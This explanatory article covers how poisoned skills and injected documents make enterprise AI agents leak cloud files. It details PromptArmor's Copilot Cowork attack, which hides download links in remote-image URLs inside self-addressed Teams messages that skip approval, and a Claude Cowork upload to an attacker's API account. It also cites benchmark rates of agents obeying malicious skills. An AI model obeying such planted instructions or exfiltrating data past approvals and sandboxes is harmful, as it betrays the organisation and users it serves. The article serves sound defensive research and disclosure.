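# Poisoned skills and plugins in enterprise assistants: how third-party extensions can leak an organisation's cloud files

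## How office assistants load skills, plugins and connectors

An office assistant, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a product built on a language model that reads an organisation's mail, files and calendars and acts in its applications for an employee. Organisations and their staff can add components written by others: skills, which are folders of written instructions; connectors, which link the assistant to another service; and plugins, which are installable packages of skills, connectors or both. All three are called extensions. An extension brings an outside author's text, and sometimes code, into a system that can open almost everything its user can. In 2026 security researchers showed that a malicious or altered extension can make an assistant exfiltrate files from an organisation's cloud storage, meaning move them out of the organisation to someone not entitled to them.

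Much of that research concerns Copilot Cowork, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that carries out multi-step tasks. Microsoft announced it on 9 March 2026, opened it to customers in its Frontier preview on 30 March, and released it generally on 16 June. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available*, it stays off until an administrator enables it. More than half of Fortune 500 companies were using it by the June release, and at the Ignite conference later that year Microsoft (2026) reported nearly 80%.

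OpenAI's ChatGPT already had plugins in 2023, and they had security problems too. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison lists them, with the date May 2023, alongside more than a dozen other products in which attackers could use planted text to steal a user's data.

Copilot Cowork is easily confused with Claude Cowork, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI*, reported that they share the Claude model and the "agentic harness", the software around a model that lets it use tools and sets its guardrails. Claude Cowork runs on the user's own computer, while Copilot Cowork runs in Microsoft's cloud, inside the customer's tenant, which is one organisation's separate area with its own users, data and settings. Copilot Cowork therefore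 cannot open files on a laptop's disk, but it can access the employee's documents in OneDrive (personal cloud storage) and SharePoint (shared team sites). Although it runs in the cloud, it can also operate the Edge browser on the user's device, as Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* explains.

### One request, from prompt to posted result

An employee might ask Cowork to recap the week's work and post it in the team's Microsoft Teams channel. Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork describes the process in five stages. Cowork receives the instruction, plans the work and loads the skills it needs, carries out each step, pauses for approval before a sensitive action, and returns the result with any files it has made.

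At the start of each conversation, Cowork checks a folder in the employee's OneDrive for custom skills, which users have written or saved there themselves. Microsoft's user guide gives the example of a weekly report skill, a file with a few lines of instructions to collect the past week's sent mail and calendar events and summarise them by project. When an employee asks for this report, Cowork loads the file and shows the skill's name in a panel beside the conversation.

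Cowork then searches mail, calendar and files through Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to read and change Microsoft 365 data. It does this with delegated permission, which lets it act as the signed-in user and access whatever that user can access. Microsoft stresses the protection this offers, since Cowork cannot open a mailbox or document that the employee could not open.

Cowork acts as the employee and inherits the employee's access, which can be broad. *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), a guide from PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, says this includes access through stale Teams memberships, to SharePoint sites open to the whole organisation and to OneDrive files that anyone with the link can open. The recap needs seven days of mail and a calendar, but it may run with access to years of documents because permissions depend on the person, not the task.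 Microsoft has since begun to offer preview customers a separate agent, Autopilot, which has its own identity and whose access administrators can limit.

Some steps need code, for instance to count messages by project or assemble a document. Cowork runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to restrict what the code can reach. The sandbox should keep the code off the open network, but it does not block access to the organisation's data. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* shows that, when the company tested the product in mid-2026, code in the sandbox could call the server Cowork uses to reach Outlook, SharePoint, Graph and its plugins. The employee sees little of this stage. Microsoft states in the application card that each action is visible in the conversation, but adds in its user guide that background operations such as script execution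 run without displaying individual steps.

Last, Cowork saves the recap to OneDrive, drafts the Teams post, shows a preview and waits for the employee to approve it.

Such a task can start with nobody at the keyboard. Employees can schedule the recap for every Friday. They can also set up tasks that start when an email or a Teams message arrives, a feature that Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) lists under automation. A message from outside the organisation can therefore start such a task.

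### What the files contain

Cowork uses an open format for skills that Anthropic created and published as a standard in December 2025. In Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a directory that contains, at minimum, a file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header of labelled fields, two of them compulsory: a name of up to 64 characters, and a description of up to 1,024 characters that covers what the skill does and when to use it. Below the header comes the body, which holds the instructions in ordinary language. The standard puts no restrictions on its format. A file for the weekly recap could look like this:

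```
---
name: weekly-recap
description: Sums up the user's working week. Use for requests
  such as "recap my week" or "write my status update".
---
1. Read the user's sent mail and calendar for the last seven days.
2. Open the documents that those messages mention.
3. Write one page, grouped by project, and save it in Word format.
4. Offer to post the page in the team's channel.
```

The folder may also hold companion files, such as reference documents, templates and scripts. Cowork accepts up to 20 companion files per skill, totalling no more than 10 MB, and up to 50 custom skills per user.

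The standard and Microsoft's developer guide define the optional header field "allowed-tools" differently. In the standard, the field lists tools that are pre-approved for the skill, while in Microsoft's guide, written during the preview, it restricts which connector tools the skill can invoke. The same line could therefore expand what a skill can do in one product and limit it in another. Both documents label the field experimental.

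A connector lets the assistant read or change data in another service, such as a customer database or a project tracker. In a Cowork plugin, the connector points to a remote server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for finding and calling the tools a server offers. A tool is a named operation with a description and a set of inputs, such as "look up a ruling" with a field for the case name. Cowork requests the list of tools from the server while it is running, according to Microsoft's *Manage plugins for Copilot Cowork*. The publisher keeps that list on its own server, outside the plugin package, so it can change the list after an organisation has installed the connector. The employee signs in to the service once, and Cowork keeps the authorisation until the employee or an administrator revokes it.

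A plugin for Cowork is a ZIP file containing the skill folders, two icons and a manifest, manifest.json, that describes the package. The manifest includes the package's identifier and version number, the developer's name, links to the developer's website, privacy statement and terms of use, and a short and a long description for the store. It also has a list of the skill folders and a list of the connectors, with each connector's display name, MCP server address and sign-in method. A package can contain up to 20 skills and 10 connectors.

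Microsoft's sample manifests do not list the mail folders, sites or documents that a skill may read. Once active, a plugin's skill works in the conversation much like a built-in one. According to Microsoft's guide for plugin users, it can read attached files, refer to earlier messages and coordinate with other active skills.

Other products are adopting the same division of labour. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) introduces a common package format that representatives of Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel developed. A plugin combines skills, which are reusable instructions, with MCP connections to live tools. The format's designers deliberately left permissions, approval, sandboxing and the publisher's identity to each product. Skills move between products just as easily without a package. Microsoft's developer guide puts the number of tools that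 read the SKILL.md format at more than 30, and its script for converting a Claude plugin copies the skill files unchanged. A skill written for one assistant can therefore run in another whose limits its author never considered.

### How a skill enters the model's context

A language model's context window is the text it can process at one time. Software divides that text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Loading a skill adds its text to the window. Assistants that follow the standard load skills in layers, so that dozens of skills do not fill the window before work begins.

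| Part of the skill | Usual size | When it enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | About 100 tokens | At the start, for every available skill |
| Body of SKILL.md | Ideally under 5,000 tokens | When the model selects the skill |
| Reference documents | No fixed limit | When the model looks them up |
| Scripts | Does not apply | Normally never: the assistant runs them without reading them in |

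Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes how a model loads a skill for PDF forms. At first, the context window holds the system prompt (the product maker's standing instructions), the name and description of each installed skill, and the user's message. The model judges from the descriptions that the PDF skill is relevant and issues a command to read the whole SKILL.md file, which adds the file's text to the same window as the user's request. The file mentions a second document about filling in forms, and the model reads that too before starting the user's task.

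The model therefore decides which skill to use based on a description written by the skill's author. Microsoft advises authors to include phrases that users are likely to type, which also helps a dishonest author get a skill selected. A skill whose description mentions reports, summaries and updates could be selected for much ordinary office work. Names offer limited protection. According to Microsoft's developer guide, a plugin's skill cannot override a built-in skill of the same name, but according to the guide for plugin users, the agent chooses between them.

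### Indirect prompt injection

The recap can also include text from outside the organisation. Sent emails usually quote the messages they answer, and their attachments may come from customers or suppliers. PromptArmor lists several channels for outside text in Cowork: incoming email, Teams messages from guests, hidden text and speaker notes in Office files, meeting invitations, web pages, and plugin responses. An attacker can plant instructions in any of these. If the assistant follows them as if they came from its user, the attack is an indirect prompt injection, so called because the attacker places text where the assistant will read it instead of typing into the assistant.

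Willison, who coined "prompt injection", took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model, however, receives the system prompt, the user's request, the skill and the quoted emails as one sequence of tokens, and which parts the model acts on depends on the text itself. Developers can put markers around outside material and train the model to give it less authority. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't guarantee that every attack will fail, and an attacker can try many wordings.

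Resistance to prompt injection has improved a great deal. In August 2026, Willison reported in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* on a test that Anthropic had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, using 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where software decides which actions may proceed without asking the user. This is strong evidence that recent models with that additional check resist injection, but weaker evidence about Cowork, which has different tools and ran on the earlier Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 at its general release.

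Willison's reservation about auto mode applies directly to extensions. A project's setup instructions might tell the agent to run a third-party package that steals data, and he could not see how any version of auto mode would protect against that. The instruction looks legitimate, and the harmful code is inside a package that somebody else wrote.

### Why a skill needs no trick

An attacker who hides a command in an email has to get past any training the model has had to treat email as information. An attacker who writes a skill doesn't face that obstacle, because the assistant loads SKILL.md to follow its instructions. Anthropic compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new hire. If developers trained the model to ignore instructions in skills, skills would stop working. A filter that searched for commands couldn't separate malicious skills from legitimate ones, because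 every skill contains commands.

For this reason the term indirect prompt injection, which PromptArmor and others use for poisoned skills, fits them only loosely. With a planted email, the model wrongly treats data as an instruction, whereas the text of a poisoned skill is an instruction and arrives by the route that the product provides for instructions. The mistake lies in the earlier assumption that whoever wrote the file was entitled to direct the assistant.

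The model can still refuse a plainly harmful step, which gives some protection, but this helps least when the step looks like ordinary office work. Legitimate skills copy files into folders, put links into messages and send summaries to outside services, and a thief needs to do little more than that. Bundled scripts weaken the safeguard further, because the assistant can run a script without loading its code into the context. A script can therefore produce the report the employee asked for and also do something else, without any sign of it in the model's context.

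Anthropic warns in its introduction to skills that a malicious skill may direct Claude to exfiltrate data. It recommends that users install skills only from trusted sources, and that they read every bundled file of any other skill before using it. A programmer can follow that advice, but a sales manager who finds a useful skill online probably cannot judge a Python script. Microsoft does not validate custom skills for users.

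A poisoned skill also stays in its folder, where Cowork finds it again at the start of every new conversation, whereas a planted email affects only the tasks that happen to read it.

### Three conditions for a leak

An assistant can follow a hostile instruction without leaking anything. Willison argues that a leak requires the assistant to combine three capabilities, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send the data out.

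The Friday recap combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. The private data is what the employee asks for. The untrusted text arrives in the quoted emails, or in the skill itself if the employee downloaded it from a stranger. Willison considers the ways to send data out almost limitless, since a tool can pass information to an attacker by calling a web service, loading an image from the attacker's server or showing the user a link to click. An office assistant can also send data out through emails, Teams posts and connectors. A connector can leak data because whatever the assistant enters into a tool's input fields goes to a server that the plugin's publisher controls.

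These capabilities can come from different extensions. Willison criticises MCP for encouraging users to mix tools from different sources. One tool may read confidential files, another may fetch text from the web, and a third may send messages. A reviewer who examined each tool separately could reasonably approve all three, but an employee who switched them on together would still give the assistant all three capabilities.

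Willison's remedy is to remove one of the capabilities altogether. He regards the ability to send data out as generally the easiest to remove, since an office assistant needs private data to be of much use and has to read outside text to handle mail. Vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases on his 2025 list, usually by blocking the particular route that the researchers had used to get data out. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, a setting that limits outbound network requests. Planted instructions can still distort an answer, but they have fewer ways to send anything to an attacker. Microsoft's sandbox applies the same idea to code. Cowork as a whole cannot go that far, because employees use it to send mail and post messages, and a malicious skill's messages leave by the same route as the ones employees want to send.

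## A poisoned skill that leaked OneDrive and SharePoint files through Teams messages

In May 2026 PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that a skill could leak an employee's files through a message addressed only to that employee. PromptArmor carried out the attack on Copilot Cowork during the Frontier preview. Cowork sent the message without asking for approval, and the files left the organisation after the employee opened the message in Teams.

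### From a weekly recap to a downloaded file

The employee in the demonstration has access to files with financial and personal data in OneDrive or SharePoint. They find a skill online and upload it to Cowork, which PromptArmor considers quite common. The injection takes up five of the skill file's 81 lines, and those five are about as long as the rest. An administrator is unlikely to notice the file because it sits in the employee's own OneDrive.

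The employee then asks Cowork to review what they worked on that week. Cowork selects the skill and looks for recent documents, as it would for any recap. The five injected lines describe a supposed service that creates document previews for the recap message. To use it, Cowork obtains a pre-authenticated download link for each file, which is a temporary web address that lets anyone who has it download the file without signing in. The employee's permissions determine which links Cowork can obtain, but they aren't checked when someone uses a link.

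Cowork then sends the employee a Teams message containing images stored on the attacker's website. The web address of each image includes a download link. The message contains no text from the documents. When the employee opens the message, Teams tries to load the images, which sends the download links to the attacker's server. The attacker finds the links in the server's request log and uses them to download the files.

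Marketing companies have long used remote images in a similar way to find out who opens their emails. They use a different image address in each recipient's copy, and a request for that address shows that the recipient has opened the email. In PromptArmor's attack, the image's address contains the key to a file.

The employee had little chance of catching the problem in time. Cowork shows a "Task complete" block that expands to list the steps it took, but PromptArmor found that the block did not show the content of the malicious message, even after a click on the Teams step. The employee could read the message only by opening it, which triggered the leak.

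The links are temporary, so the employee must also open the message before they expire for the attack to work. PromptArmor does not say how long the links lasted. Administrators can stop Cowork from getting the links by blocking downloads from a SharePoint site, but this also prevents employees from opening the site's files in desktop applications.

PromptArmor adds that a web page or a connected MCP server could supply the injection instead of a skill. However, it reports trial results only for the skill, and the other versions could be much less successful because the model is trained to resist instructions in outside text.

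### Why nobody had to approve the message

Each capability in this chain has an ordinary use. Programs use download links to pass files to one another, and people send themselves reminders and briefings. Teams and Outlook display remote images because many legitimate messages contain them. PromptArmor calls the agent's capabilities benign in isolation and attributes the risk to how the connected systems work together.

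The approval step should have interrupted the chain. Microsoft wrote in its user guide for the preview that Cowork asks for permission before "sensitive actions, like sending an email or posting a message in Teams". But PromptArmor found that Cowork sent emails and Teams messages immediately, without asking, when the recipient was the user it was working for. Users had no setting to change this.

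A customer had come across the same behaviour six weeks earlier. In *Cowork can't send emails?*, a post on Microsoft's community forum, VirginiaH1 (2026) complained that Cowork could send email only to the user's own address. Messages to anyone else failed because the approval request never appeared on screen. Cowork's explanation was that emails to oneself "appear to be auto-approved". An assistant's account of its own platform is weak evidence, but the test email supports it, because it went through while the approval step was broken.

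The exception is unsafe when displaying a message makes the recipient's software contact somebody else's server. That request can leak data even if the message only summarises the recipient's own files, which they are entitled to read. Teams makes the request outside Cowork's sandbox, so limits on the sandbox's network access do not prevent it.

PromptArmor's later overview, *What is the risk of each Microsoft Copilot?*, notes more generally that an assistant's output can leak data without any explicit action such as emailing an outsider. The company had already demonstrated a related leak with agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents. When those agents wrote a web address in a Teams chat, Teams fetched a preview of the page. An attacker who could get an agent to add private data to the address would receive that data in the preview request.

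An approval request would have been an imperfect safeguard. The employee had asked for a recap, so a message with document previews would not have looked strange. Microsoft's approval window shows a draft of the message and lets the user open the technical details. An unfamiliar web address might stand out there, but few employees would look. The request would still have paused any unattended run.

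### What five trials can show

PromptArmor ran the attack five times, and Cowork completed the whole chain each time. The injection succeeded whenever Cowork invoked the skill, however the employee worded the request.

Five runs leave a wide range of possible success rates. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of five successes in five runs is *p*⁵, which is about 2.5% when *p* is 48%. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate therefore extends from about 48% to 100%. Twenty successes in twenty runs would have raised the lower end to about 83%.

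The trials therefore show that the attack was not a rare accident, but its true success rate could be anywhere from slightly over half to nearly 100%. The difference may matter little to the victim, because the attack can run again whenever Cowork selects the skill. The interval also accounts only for chance, and it applies to one injection in one skill, on the product as it was that spring. PromptArmor does not say how many other versions of the five lines it tried first.

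PromptArmor first used the "auto" model setting, which switched between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It then selected Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two, and the same injection leaked more documents. With "auto", Cowork had found files in the usual document locations. Opus 4.7 searched more thoroughly and added every document from that week's earlier Cowork sessions. A model that is better at finding the right files for a recap will also leak more files if it follows an attacker's instructions.

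### Controlled tests of injection through skills

Researchers have measured how often such attacks work across many skills and models, mostly with programming agents. In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) made 202 test cases by inserting malicious instructions into 23 skills and pairing them with ordinary tasks. They ran these on OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, with models up to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

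Some of the inserted instructions were plainly destructive, such as deleting the whole file system. The agents carried out 8.5% of these obvious attacks with Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.9% with Opus 4.5 and 68.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Other instructions could be legitimate or harmful depending on the organisation. For example, a skill for making presentations included an instruction to back up every edited file to a "central server". A company might well want that, but the model cannot determine from the skill alone who owns the server. PromptArmor's preview service is ambiguous in the same way.

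Schmotz and colleagues therefore ran the ambiguous cases with a policy that allowed the action, with one that prohibited it, and with no policy. With no policy, the rate ranged from 41% for Haiku 4.5 to 79% for Gemini 3 Flash. A prohibition generally lowered the rate but did not bring it to zero.

The position of the injection in the file made a large difference. Results did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, across four alternative versions of the user's task, which agrees with PromptArmor's observation about the wording of the employee's request. Adding a sentence to the skill's description as well as its body raised the average attack success rate across three models from 26.1% to 43.7%, even though a policy prohibited the action.

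*SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including the two that Cowork was using when PromptArmor attacked it. An agent running Opus 4.7 wrote most of the attacks and revised them when a detector flagged them. The final set has 879 attacks on 71 skills, all run in isolated containers with invented data. A program without a language model checked whether each harm had occurred, for example whether data had reached a simulated attacker's server.

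In 687 of the attacks, the skill contains the harmful content from the start, as PromptArmor's did. The table gives the success rates for these attacks. The third column counts only the runs in which the agent read or ran the poisoned file.

| Agent and model | All attacks | When the agent used the poisoned file | Data exfiltration only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
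| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 62.6% | 31.4% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 81.7% | 51.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 85.6% | 76.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 90.7% | 82.4% |

Some of the apparent resistance was luck, because the agent never accessed the file. Opus 4.7 explicitly refused the malicious step most often, in 37.8% of runs, compared with less than 5% for the two GPT models. When an attack succeeded, the agent still completed the user's task correctly in about 48% of cases on average, so a correct result doesn't show that the skill was safe.

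PromptArmor's injection succeeded five times in a row. Even at Sonnet 4.6's 31.4% rate for data exfiltration, that would happen only about three times in a thousand, so the injection must have been considerably more effective in Cowork than the average exfiltration attack was in Claude Code.

One likely reason is that PromptArmor used a single injection it knew worked, whereas the benchmark averages over many. The products also differ. When Ning and colleagues moved Opus 4.7 from Claude Code to another harness, OpenCode, the overall success rate rose from 27.4% to 35.1%. When they moved GPT-5.4 from Codex to OpenCode, it fell from 86.3% to 76.1%. So a model's rate in one product is only a rough guide to its rate in another.

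The choice of recipient may also have helped PromptArmor's attack succeed. Ning and colleagues found that agents resist attacks better when the theft is overt, such as when they must send data to an outside server. In PromptArmor's attack, Cowork only had to message its own user. This could have made the step look safer to the model as well as to the approval system, although nobody has tested that explanation.

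Attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded 69.6% of the time when the harmful content was in the skill's code, compared with 20.8% when it was in documents such as SKILL.md. Agents often ran the scripts without reading them. The GPT models were instead more vulnerable to written instructions. PromptArmor's successful attack on Opus 4.7 used written instructions, which this model resists better than scripts.

Warnings and scanners helped only partly. When Ning and colleagues added a warning about malicious skills to the system prompt, the most effective attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time against nearly every agent. The better of two widely used scanners, in its best configuration, detected 55.6% of the attacks that were harmful from the start. Detection rates vary widely with the test set. *SkillSecurer* (2026) cites rates of up to 98% for detectors built on language models and 21% to 35%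 for scanners that use fixed rules.

Later research has extended the tests to some newer models. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (October 2026) examines skills that save harmful content to a file, where it takes effect in a later session. Between 70% and 82% of these attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash, depending on the type of attack and which part of the skill contained it.

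The most recent Claude models resist most injections in ordinary content. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which attackers had 15 attempts at each target. Their success rate was 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. These attacks did not arrive through skill files, so the rates may not be as low for poisoned skills.

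*On Task, Off Track* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. Its injections are also placed in ordinary content, but some are designed to produce a result close to what the user requested. In one set of agent tasks, these succeeded against Opus 5 in 3.4% of first attempts, compared with 0.7% for standard injections with a fixed, unrelated goal. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 13.7% and 0.8%, and the rate for injections close to the task rose to 32.4% with three attempts. The author of a skill knows what kind of task will trigger it and can easily make the harmful step resemble that task, as PromptArmor did with its document previews. Opus 5 may well resist poisoned skills better than Opus 4.7 did, but these studies did not test that.

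### Recurring tasks

A weekly review is an obvious candidate for a scheduled task. PromptArmor warns that the injection then takes effect repeatedly while nobody is there to stop it. Even if the attack worked only 48% of the time, the lower end of the interval from the five trials, a weekly task would have about a 93% chance of leaking files at least once in four weeks. This assumes that the runs are independent and that the employee opens the messages in time.

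Scheduling also helps the attacker replace links that expire, because each run can obtain new ones, including links to documents created in the past week. The employee will probably open the message promptly because they asked for it.

The exception for messages to oneself is especially convenient for scheduled tasks. One example in Microsoft's user guide is "Send me a daily briefing every morning at 9 AM". If Cowork needed approval to send that message, the briefing would wait until the employee was at the computer to approve it. Microsoft has not said that this is why the exception exists, but removing it altogether would make such briefings much less useful.

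The remaining 192 attacks that Ning and colleagues tested exploit repeated use of a skill. The first task changes the skill's files without visible harm, and the damage occurs when a later task uses the skill again. These attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 51.6% of the time, about as often as the others, but the model openly refused in only 2.1% of runs, compared with 25.3% for the others. Because the preparation and the harm occurred in different sessions, the model had less chance of detecting either as part of an attack. Similarly, an employee who watched the first run of a scheduled task and saw nothing wrong could wrongly conclude that later runs would be safe.

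### PromptArmor's reason for publishing, and Microsoft's position

PromptArmor sees the leak as a design risk that comes from letting agents act with delegated authority across all of an organisation's connected software. It published the attack so that users would know what risks they were accepting. By contrast, it reported a separate flaw in Cowork's sandbox to Microsoft and described it publicly after Microsoft had confirmed a fix.

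Willison (2026), commenting on the demonstration in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, called preventing data theft the biggest continuing challenge in designing agentic systems.

However, this leak depended on a narrow rule that Microsoft could change without redesigning Cowork. Microsoft could require approval for messages to oneself that contain remote images, or remove remote images from messages that Cowork writes. Either change would have stopped PromptArmor's attack while still letting employees receive plain text briefings automatically.

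Both measures would fit Microsoft's stated approach. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists user consent and deterministic blocking of known exfiltration methods among the company's defences. Deterministic blocking means software stops a particular method every time, whatever the model outputs. Remote images were already a familiar way to steal data from assistants, so the demonstration revealed a gap in defences that Microsoft had said it used.

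Microsoft does not appear to have replied publicly to the report, and it is unclear whether the exception still exists. In documentation from 19 June 2026, three days after Cowork's general release, Microsoft still stated that Cowork pauses for approval before important actions such as sending an email. In August, Microsoft used narrower wording on its support page *Get started with Cowork*, which listed "actions involving other people", such as emails and messages, among those that need approval. Read literally, this leaves out a message to oneself, but the page may describe the version for personal accounts. According to the same page, Cowork may collect the approvals for a scheduled task in advance so that the task can run unattended.

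An administrator can check the current behaviour by asking Cowork to send a harmless message to the administrator's own address. If the message arrives without an approval request, the exception still applies in that tenant. The test would not show whether Teams and Outlook load remote images in messages that Cowork writes.

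## Two sandboxes from which data left through trusted services

The Teams leak bypassed Copilot Cowork's sandbox because Teams loaded the attacker's images outside it. In 2026 PromptArmor also demonstrated two attacks that sent data out from inside a sandbox, despite limits on its network access. Anthropic's Claude Cowork let code in its sandbox contact only a short list of domains, but the list included Anthropic's own domain, where the attacker had an account. Microsoft built Copilot Cowork's sandbox to keep code off the internet, but a script could make a file service outside the sandbox contact the attacker's server.

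### From a chat product to Claude Cowork

The flaw behind the Claude Cowork attack existed before Cowork was released. In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger examined a new feature that let code in the sandbox of Claude's chat product connect to the internet. The default setting, "Package managers only", allowed connections to a short list of domains, mostly sites that programmers install software from. The first entry on the list was Anthropic's API, the interface other programs use to access Claude.

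Anthropic's customers can upload files through this API. Each request includes an API key, which is a secret code that identifies the customer whose account will receive the file. An attacker can also become a customer. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger describes an attack in which a user asks Claude to summarise a document that contains planted instructions. The instructions make Claude copy the user's last chat conversation into a file and upload it with the attacker's key. The attacker can take up to 30 MB per upload and can repeat the upload.

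The attack worked on the first try. Claude then refused the instructions for some time, particularly when they contained a readable API key, and Rehberger had to disguise them before the attack worked again.

Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. Rehberger considered the problem a security vulnerability, because an adversary could exploit the default network setting. On 30 October Anthropic told him that such reports were in scope and that it had closed his by mistake, but the upload route stayed open. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* mentions that Anthropic was asked whether it planned a fix, but gives no answer.

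Eleven weeks after Rehberger's report, Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview with the same route open. PromptArmor demonstrated this two days later. In its *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the user connects a folder of confidential real estate documents and uploads a Word file found online that looks like a skill. The file also contains instructions formatted so that a reader cannot see them. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the documents with this "skill", Claude runs a command that uploads the largest file to the attacker's Anthropic account. That file is a loan estimate with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. Cowork never asks for approval, and the attacker can then question Claude about the document.

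The attack took these files from the user's own computer and nothing from OneDrive or SharePoint. Claude Cowork ran code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which could access the folder the user had connected and almost nothing else on the disk. An employee who connected a folder that OneDrive synchronises with the laptop would presumably have exposed those copies too, though PromptArmor did not test this.

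The Word file was called a skill, but Claude opened it as a document, using another skill for reading Word files. PromptArmor notes that an ordinary document would have worked equally well. This makes the attack a more typical indirect prompt injection than the Copilot Cowork skill that leaked files through Teams. Still, the user had told Claude to work according to the file, which probably made Claude more likely to accept its hidden instructions.

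PromptArmor ran the attack on Claude Haiku, a smaller model, and also got Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injection better, to upload customer records by the same route. In the Opus test, the user was developing an AI tool and uploaded a malicious integration guide. PromptArmor gives no success rates for either model, so the tests show only that the attack was possible.

### Anthropic's response and the fix

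When Anthropic released Claude Cowork, it advised users to avoid giving it access to sensitive local files and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) observed that this put much of the responsibility on users. PromptArmor pointed out that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, and agreed with Willison that it was unfair to expect people who don't program to recognise such actions. Users who expanded the "Running command" block could read the full upload request, but to see anything wrong with it, they would have had to know that the API key in it was not theirs.

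Within days, Anthropic said it planned to update the virtual machine and the way it interacted with the API, according to a 16 January report, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026).

Anthropic explained the change in May in *How we contain Claude across products*. It attributes the discovery to an outside report without naming anyone, but Willison (2026) recognised the file-upload route as one he had written about before. Anthropic wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The filter on outgoing traffic had let the files through because their destination was on the approved list.

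Anthropic added a proxy, a program that intercepts requests on their way to the API. When Cowork starts a virtual machine, it gives the machine a token, a temporary credential for that session. The proxy passes only requests that carry this token, so it rejects uploads that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Rehberger had proposed the same principle in October, suggesting that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

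The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because, on Anthropic's servers, an upload from a hijacked Cowork session with the attacker's key looks the same as an upload from the attacker's own program.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) described the fix as in place in July. Anthropic gives no date for it. Anthropic also describes the fix only for Cowork, so it is unclear whether the chat product where Rehberger found the flaw has the same protection.

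Researchers have since found other weaknesses in Claude Cowork's isolation. According to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026), the security company Armadin replaced the domain list in the Windows version with one that allows every domain. Anthropic does not consider this a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer. In *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported a flaw that exposed files on Macs and that Anthropic had partially mitigated by late July.

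### What a list of domains cannot check

A domain list controls which servers a program can contact. If a server belongs to one company and holds only that company's data, the list also more or less determines who receives what the program sends. But a cloud service receives many customers' data at the same address, and another part of the request determines whose account the data goes to. The table compares an upload to the user's own account with the attacker's upload.

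| | Upload to the user's account | Upload to the attacker's account |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Anthropic's API | Anthropic's API |
| Operation | Store a file | Store a file |
| Credential | The session token | The attacker's API key |
| Domain list | Allows it | Allows it |
| Anthropic's later proxy | Allows it | Blocks it |

Cowork cannot work without Anthropic's API, so Anthropic's domain had to stay on the list. With that domain allowed, a longer or stricter list would not have helped.

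Anthropic now calls an entry on the list a "capability grant", meaning that permitting a domain permits every function that a program can reach there. Whoever approved the API so that Claude could answer questions had also approved file uploads to any Anthropic account. To review a list properly, an administrator would therefore need to know what each service can do and who else can open an account with it.

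Rehberger thought it quite possible that other domains on the list allowed similar attacks, but did not demonstrate one. GitHub may be such a domain, because it stores files for anyone who signs up and Anthropic's documentation names it among the permitted sites in the chat product.

Checking the account as well as the domain takes more work. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a filter that only forwards it can read the name of the site but not the credential inside the request. Anthropic's proxy has to intercept the traffic to read the credential. It also has to recognise a valid one, which is simple for a company that issues the tokens itself. An organisation that wanted the same protection for GitHub or a cloud storage provider would need a separate rule for each, based on how that service identifies its customers.

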